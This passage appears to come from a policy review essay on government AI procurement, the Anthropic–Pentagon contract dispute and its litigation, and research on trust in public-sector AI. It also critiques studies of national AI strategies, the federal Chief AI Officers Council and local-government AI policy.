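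The auditors also found support for the 2022 paper's concern that agencies would keep relearning the same lessons. None of the four agencies required staff to record what they learned from buying AI. VA dropped a tool that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts because it didn't improve on existing tools enough to justify the cost. Staff didn't record any lessons, although VA had several other AI projects on suicide prevention. Officials at every agency said they had to work out for themselves how to buy AI. GAO recommended that all four agencies collect these lessons and send them to a shared repository run by GSA, and all four agreed.

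However, GAO's evidence gives some support to letting agencies try many different AI products. A senior GSA official compared today's AI market to search engines in the early 2000s and warned against committing to the next AltaVista. Maven, a defence programme that finds possible targets in imagery, gave several vendors small contracts to test their products before it placed larger orders. This is a careful way to buy, though it would look like fragmentation in a count of contracts. The government still lacks a way to pass on the results of such tests, and providing one would cost far less than controlling spending centrally.

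GAO notes that in July 2025 the Defense Department signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies. One of them was Anthropic. The agreements were "other transaction agreements", which are generally exempt from the standard purchasing rules. They give both sides more flexibility but risk reducing accountability and transparency.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

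Denford and colleagues cite Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which began over contract terms, as an example of what can happen "when AI meets warfare". The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically or see directly how the military used the model.

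In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated surveillance with AI. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered every departmental contract for AI services to include an "any lawful use" clause. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it did not, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

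Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the label and barred defence contractors from doing business with the company. The department then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. (The administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) The agreement, which allowed but did not guarantee spending of up to $200 million, had been meant to run for two years and had lasted about eight months.

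Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. By April the courts had ruled differently, and MeriTalk reported that the company was shut out of defence contracts but could go on working with other agencies while the cases proceeded. The 2026 Brookings study, published in May, says that Hegseth's label effectively ended the whole federal government's work with Anthropic. This was already out of date, and the order to civilian agencies had come from the president, not Hegseth.

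On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, had denied it a fair process, and had no sound basis for calling it a risk. The judge stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor but could not impose sweeping penalties on one that disagreed with it. The judge also noted that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on its Mythos model. A week later, Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that officials were divided.

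But the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which considered the label under the other law, upheld the Pentagon's decision on 25 September by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. The majority held that weighing the risks of new technology was part of the secretary's job. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, considers a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

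Denford and colleagues expect many more such conflicts. That is plausible because, under Hegseth's clause, any AI company that wants to limit how the military uses its product now has to give up either the limit or the contract.

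## Who should govern public-sector AI and answer for its failures

In the dispute over Claude, a supplier tried to limit what a government could do with its product. People affected by public AI have no contract they can refuse to sign. They depend on the agency to use the system well and to put things right when it fails. In *Pathways to Trusted Progress with Artificial Intelligence*, Desouza and Dawson (2023) asked what would make people willing to rely on agencies in this way. Their report came out of a workshop with senior Australian officials that the IBM Center for The Business of Government held in Canberra on 11 May 2023. The head of IBM Australia co-signed the foreword.

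### Trust in AI and trust in government

Following an older model from management research, Desouza and Dawson split trust into three beliefs: that the trusted party is competent (ability), keeps to ethical principles (integrity) and means well (benevolence). People can hold these beliefs about a government and about an AI system separately. For example, someone may be sure that a tax office's software calculates tax correctly but doubt that the office will treat rich and poor taxpayers alike.

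The separation doesn't work well for benevolence, which the paper describes as the belief that the AI has good intentions. Only the officials who chose a fraud-scoring program's purpose can have intentions toward a claimant, so doubts about the system's benevolence are really doubts about the agency.

Their evidence on trust in government is the 2022 Edelman Trust Barometer, a survey by a public relations firm. It found that 52% of Australians trusted their government to do the right thing, nine points fewer than a year earlier. They link the fall to perceived corruption, economic worries and declining trust between people, and note that few of these causes involve computer systems. They also point out that people happily use AI every day, for example to unlock their phones, but this is weak evidence of trust in government AI, which people often can't opt out of.

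On public acceptance of AI in government, they rely on a 2022 article by Gesk and Leyer in *Government Information Quarterly*. General services, such as a broad health programme, reach most people without a request, while specific services, such as a traffic ticket, concern one person.

| Role of the AI | Specific service | General service |
|---|---|---|
| Acts alone | Highly unwilling | Somewhat willing |
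| Acts partly under human direction | Somewhat willing | Highly willing |
| Advises a person who decides | Highly willing | Highly willing |

Desouza and Dawson conclude that agencies should err on the side of more human involvement. But two of the three failures they describe involved systems that left later decisions to people. Rotterdam began scoring welfare recipients for fraud risk in 2017. Being young, female, single or a parent raised a person's score, as did looking unkempt, and a high score led to an investigation. In the United States, Northpointe sells courts a risk score for offenders based on 137 questions, though judges still do the sentencing. The company refuses to release the algorithm. The news organisation ProPublica reported that the scores were biased by race, which Northpointe disputed. A biased score can do harm even when AI only advises a human, which may be the role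 the public is most comfortable with.

The third failure was that Universal Credit, a British benefit, underpaid people who received wages more than once a month. The authors blame a programming error "in the AI", but nothing in their account suggests that the system learned from data.

They also seem to have merged two Dutch cases. They write that a court ordered Rotterdam to stop, but the February 2020 ruling they cite concerned SyRI, a national system. According to Yigitcanlar, Corchado Rodriguez and colleagues, Rotterdam suspended its own system in 2021 after an external ethics review. The difference matters because a court can compel a city to stop using a harmful system, whereas a reviewer can usually only advise it to.

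None of the three cases is Australian, although Australia had a notorious one in Robodebt. Under this automated scheme, the government unlawfully demanded money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients. A royal commission reported on it in July 2023, the same month that Desouza and Dawson's report came out.

### Six recommendations and no named official

Besides human involvement, Desouza and Dawson make five recommendations:

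- **Justifiability:** the agency explains to the public why it needs the system and what value it will bring, much as a business case does for managers.
- **Explainability:** the agency can state what data trained the system, why the algorithm suits the task and how staff maintain it. An agency that can't should reconsider the system or cancel it.
- **Contestability:** people can question the data and the design before launch, and challenge individual decisions afterwards.
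- **Safety:** staff and citizens log problems in a public database, which alerts senior officials and reports back to whoever raised the problem.
- **Stability:** the system treats similar cases alike, and when conditions change its performance declines gradually enough for staff to notice and step in.

Contestability would have helped most in the three failures, because each harmed people through decisions about them as individuals. A Rotterdam mother who knew that having children had raised her score could have objected. The incident database is also practical, and would help an agency see that many separate complaints had the same cause.

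However, none of the recommendations settles who must answer for harm. Under Australia's voluntary AI ethics principles, which the authors list, the people responsible for a system should be identifiable and accountable. In their own advice, the authors come closest to this when they praise Amsterdam and Helsinki, whose public registers give the name and contact details of the person responsible for each algorithm. They don't discuss who should compensate victims, or who outside the agency should have the power to switch a system off.

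### What national AI strategies show

Officials at the Canberra workshop wanted common standards from the highest level of government, not from each department. A national AI strategy is an obvious place for them. Brookings' *How different countries view artificial intelligence*, an early piece in the same series as Desouza's strategy studies, covered 34 plans totalling more than 1,700 pages. Most plans gave little or no detail on who would do what by when, had no performance measures and did not address the effect of AI on public finances. None had a plan for communicating with the public.

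Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2023), in *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies*, compared 34 plans on six attributes. They recorded which components of each attribute a plan discussed, worked out three typical profiles per attribute (high, medium and low), and assigned every country to the nearest profile. The table lists some of the countries they name.

| Attribute | What the authors looked for | Rated high | Rated low |
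|---|---|---|---|
| Data management | Data exchange, privacy, security | China, India, Japan, Spain, US | Austria, Canada, Sweden, UAE |
| Algorithmic management | Ethics, bias, transparency, trust | Australia, India, Russia, US | Austria, Canada, China |
| AI governance | Regulation, risk, security, inequality, intellectual property, interoperability | China, Germany, Russia, UK, US | Austria, Canada, Japan |
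| Capacity development | 14 sources of skills and research, such as universities and tax incentives | India, Mexico, US | Canada, Russia, Singapore |
| Industries | Eight target industries | China, Spain, US | Canada, Mexico, Sweden |
| Public services | 11 government functions | Australia, Spain, US | Canada |

The US was high on all six attributes and Canada low on all six. Culturally similar countries did not group together. Only three pairs of countries had identical profiles: Belgium and the UK, France and Serbia, and Sweden and the United Arab Emirates.

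A plan's text shows what a government chose to mention. Under this method, a passing sentence on bias counts as much as a chapter, and a promise as much as a law. The ranking for breadth also depends on how the counting is done. The earlier Brookings piece ranked Italy first, followed by France, Germany, New Zealand and the US.

A country's AI plan can differ widely from its practice, as Canada shows. Desouza and Dawson recommended Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment as a model for other governments, but five months later the cluster analysis rated the country's plan low on governance. Brookings' *How countries are leveraging computing power*, which ranks countries by supercomputers, research and investment, places Canada among the "Leaders". The plans are just as poor a guide to defence. The cluster analysis found that no country listed it as a target industry, a result its authors doubted,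 yet the Pentagon dominates federal AI contracts in the US.

Their general descriptions of the plans don't always match their ratings. They describe China, India and Japan as mainly interested in the promise of AI and the US as more concerned with its dangers. Yet they rate China high on governance, and India's plan covers all four of the algorithmic issues they looked for.

Denford and colleagues also compared the clusters with countries' scores on the seven aspects of AI performance in the Global AI Index. Countries with little about public services in their plans tended to score lower on research, development, government strategy and commercial activity. The authors say this "demonstrates" that governments need to lead in adopting AI. Correlations can't establish that, and the index's government strategy score partly measures national strategies, so some overlap with the clusters is built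 in. If the authors tested all three profiles of all six attributes against all seven scores, they ran 126 correlations. About six of those would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, and the authors report eight, without giving their size.

A plan that covers more is not necessarily better. The authors compare the US plan to a restaurant with the most complete menu, where not every dish will be good, and warn that trying to do everything may distract from priorities. Kerry and Mishra (2026) go further in *What national AI plans get wrong and how to fix them*. They use data on private investment from 2014 to 2025 to argue that countries do best with AI in industries where they are already strong, and should pick two or three for priority. A country that took this advice would focus on few industries, so its plan could score low on Denford's list of industries even if it was a good one.

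### Two ways to run federal AI

Three years later, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) tried to infer a government's priorities from its rules and the people it appoints. *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* studies the Chief AI Officers Council, which the Biden administration created in 2024 to coordinate agencies' use of AI. The council's members are mainly the chief AI officers whom agencies had to appoint under Biden's 2023 executive order.

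Desouza and his coauthors call Biden's approach "governance-led adoption", in which agencies were to adopt AI under a system of reviews, inventories and minimum safeguards for uses that affect people's rights or safety. They call Trump's approach "adoption-led governance", in which agencies are to deploy AI quickly. Rules remain, but they should remove obstacles and help the US compete, particularly with China.

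The change matters most for risk management. Suppose an agency wants a tool that ranks disability claims by urgency. Under governance-led adoption, the agency must finish testing and review before launch, and reviewers can hold the tool back. Under adoption-led governance, the agency expects to launch. It asks reviewers which risks are serious enough to prevent the launch and deals with the others while the tool is in use. Legal and oversight staff may do similar work in both cases, but in the second they have to show why the agency should wait.

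The break is less sharp in written policy. Trump revoked Biden's order, but his budget office kept the chief AI officers, the inventories and the purchasing reforms, as Brookings found in its wider study of federal adoption. The CAIO Council's *About CAIOC* page still lists helping agencies comply with the budget office's memos among the council's purposes.

AI governance under Biden was also more limited than the label suggests. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) examined what agencies had published by October 2024. Of 42 agencies with compliance plans, 37 mentioned an internal body to govern AI, but only 14 had set up safeguards for generative AI and only nine explained how these worked. Of 80 chief AI officers, 71 also held another senior job. Agencies that requested money for the role, excluding the Defense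 Department, asked for an average of $270,000.

### Who sits on the council

Denford and colleagues support their two models with data on council members' careers. They report that 89% of Trump-era members had their previous job in government, compared with 19% of Biden-era members. From this they infer that Biden's council brought in ideas from outside government and that Trump's applies AI inside it.

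The groups are tiny, with nine Trump-era members and 17 from the Biden era. The 89% is eight people out of nine, so recoding one person would move it by 11 points. The 19% doesn't fit a group of 17, since three members would make 18% and four would make 24%. Three out of 16 is 19%, so the percentage probably excludes one member.

More importantly, they coded Biden-era members by their last role before joining the council but Trump-era members by their current role, which for a serving official is almost by definition in government.

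Other records contradict the 19%. MeriTalk's 2024 *Meet the Expanded Roster of Federal Agency CAIOs* names nine of the 17 as agencies' chief AI officers, and two more, both already federal officials, as the council's chair and vice chair. Wang and colleagues found that only one agency, the Justice Department, had appointed its chief AI officer from outside government, and none of the nine worked there. Three others on the list, Antony Blinken, Shalanda Young and Arati Prabhakar, had been in senior federal posts since at least 2022. At least 14 of the 17, or 82%, were therefore already in government when they joined. The 19% may be based on the jobs members held before these posts, which would mean comparing one group's earlier careers with the other's present ones.

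The membership lists are no more reliable. Six of the nine "Trump-era" members (Christopher Alvares, Todd Conklin, Brian Epley, Helena Fu, Jonathan Mayer and Gary Stevens) were already chief AI officers under Biden, according to MeriTalk. Mayer, a former professor, was the only outsider in Wang's data. GovCIO Media's *Who’s in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*, a roster last updated in October 2026, shows that he left the Justice Department in early 2025. The roster also shows that Mangala Kuppa and Vijay Sharma, both on the Biden list, still lead AI at the Labor and Education departments.

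The Trump list is also far from complete. The CAIO Council's *Leadership & Members* page lists a chair, Gregory Barbaccia, and 21 agencies. The nine people in the study are Barbaccia and officials from eight of those agencies, none from the Defense Department. One of the nine is Secretary of State Marco Rubio, although his department has a separate acting chief AI officer.

So the personnel data can't show that the council changed from outsiders to insiders. The evidence for the two models has to come from the executive orders and memos, which do support a change of emphasis.

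### Benefits, risks and empty posts

Denford and colleagues think the governance model gave agencies a common language, shared expectations and a presumption that they would advance together. They think its weakness was too little attention to putting ideas into practice. The execution model may bring faster results where an agency has a clear use for AI, skilled staff and good data. Agencies without these could fall behind, and Denford and colleagues fear that federal AI governance will become "a contest over execution capacity". They want the council to spread staff and working methods to weaker agencies.

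The warning is sensible, but their evidence for it is the Defense Department's dominance of AI contracts, which predates Trump's return. They also say less about the people AI affects than about the agencies. Under the execution model, when someone is wrongly refused a benefit, the decision is more likely to have come from a system whose known risks the agency had planned to handle later.

Such a person might also struggle to learn who is responsible. In October 2026 GovCIO Media could not establish who led AI at the Justice, Energy, Homeland Security or Housing departments, or at the Social Security Administration. Several other agencies had only acting officers. (Trump ordered agencies in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so some of these officials are now chief SI officers.) An empty post matters more for accountability than whether its last holder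 came from a company or another agency.

### Cities and Australia

Desouza has done most of his recent research on smart cities, which use data and software to run urban services, in teams led by Tan Yigitcanlar, a professor of urban planning at QUT. Both helped write the framework in *Responsible Urban Innovation with Local Government Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Yigitcanlar, Corchado and colleagues, 2021). Desouza is one of seven chief investigators on a project to write guidelines for Australian local governments, which the Australian Research Council is funding from 2022 to 2026. QUT's page for the project, *Responsible Urban Innovation with Artificial Intelligence Systems for Local Governments*, lists 30 selected outputs. Desouza's name is on five, including the framework and the chatbot study.

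Of those five, *Understanding local government responsible AI strategy* (David, Yigitcanlar and colleagues, 2024) is the closest to the question of accountability. It analysed 26 AI policies from local governments around the world for signs of responsible innovation. The policies most often mentioned public participation and careful deliberation. Accountability, explainability, adaptability and sustainability were among the least common features.

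Other project members wrote its more widely published findings. Yigitcanlar, Corchado Rodriguez and colleagues thank Desouza for contributing to the research but don't list him as an author. They found 262 uses of AI in 170 local governments, and only 26 of those governments had published an AI policy by May 2023. In their survey of residents in Australia, Spain and the US, 68% did not know that local governments have, or could have, policies on AI.

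*Local governments are using AI more and more*, a later IDM article by Yigitcanlar and four QUT researchers, presents the project's six priorities for councils. Desouza is not an author of this article either. The first priority is clear accountability, including who answers for a system and when a human must oversee it, which fills the main gap in the 2023 trust report. An independent survey of more than 300 officers at 75 Australian councils, by the law firm Maddocks, supports the concern. It found that governance was not keeping up with the use of AI (GovTech Review, *Report reveals AI governance gap in Victorian local councils*, 2026).

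Desouza has written far less about Australian AI policy than about the US federal government's. The trust report is his most direct advice to the Australian government, but its recommendations would suit almost any country. He and Dawson describe Australia's ethics principles as "aspirational" and want agencies to put them into practice, but take no position on whether they should become law.
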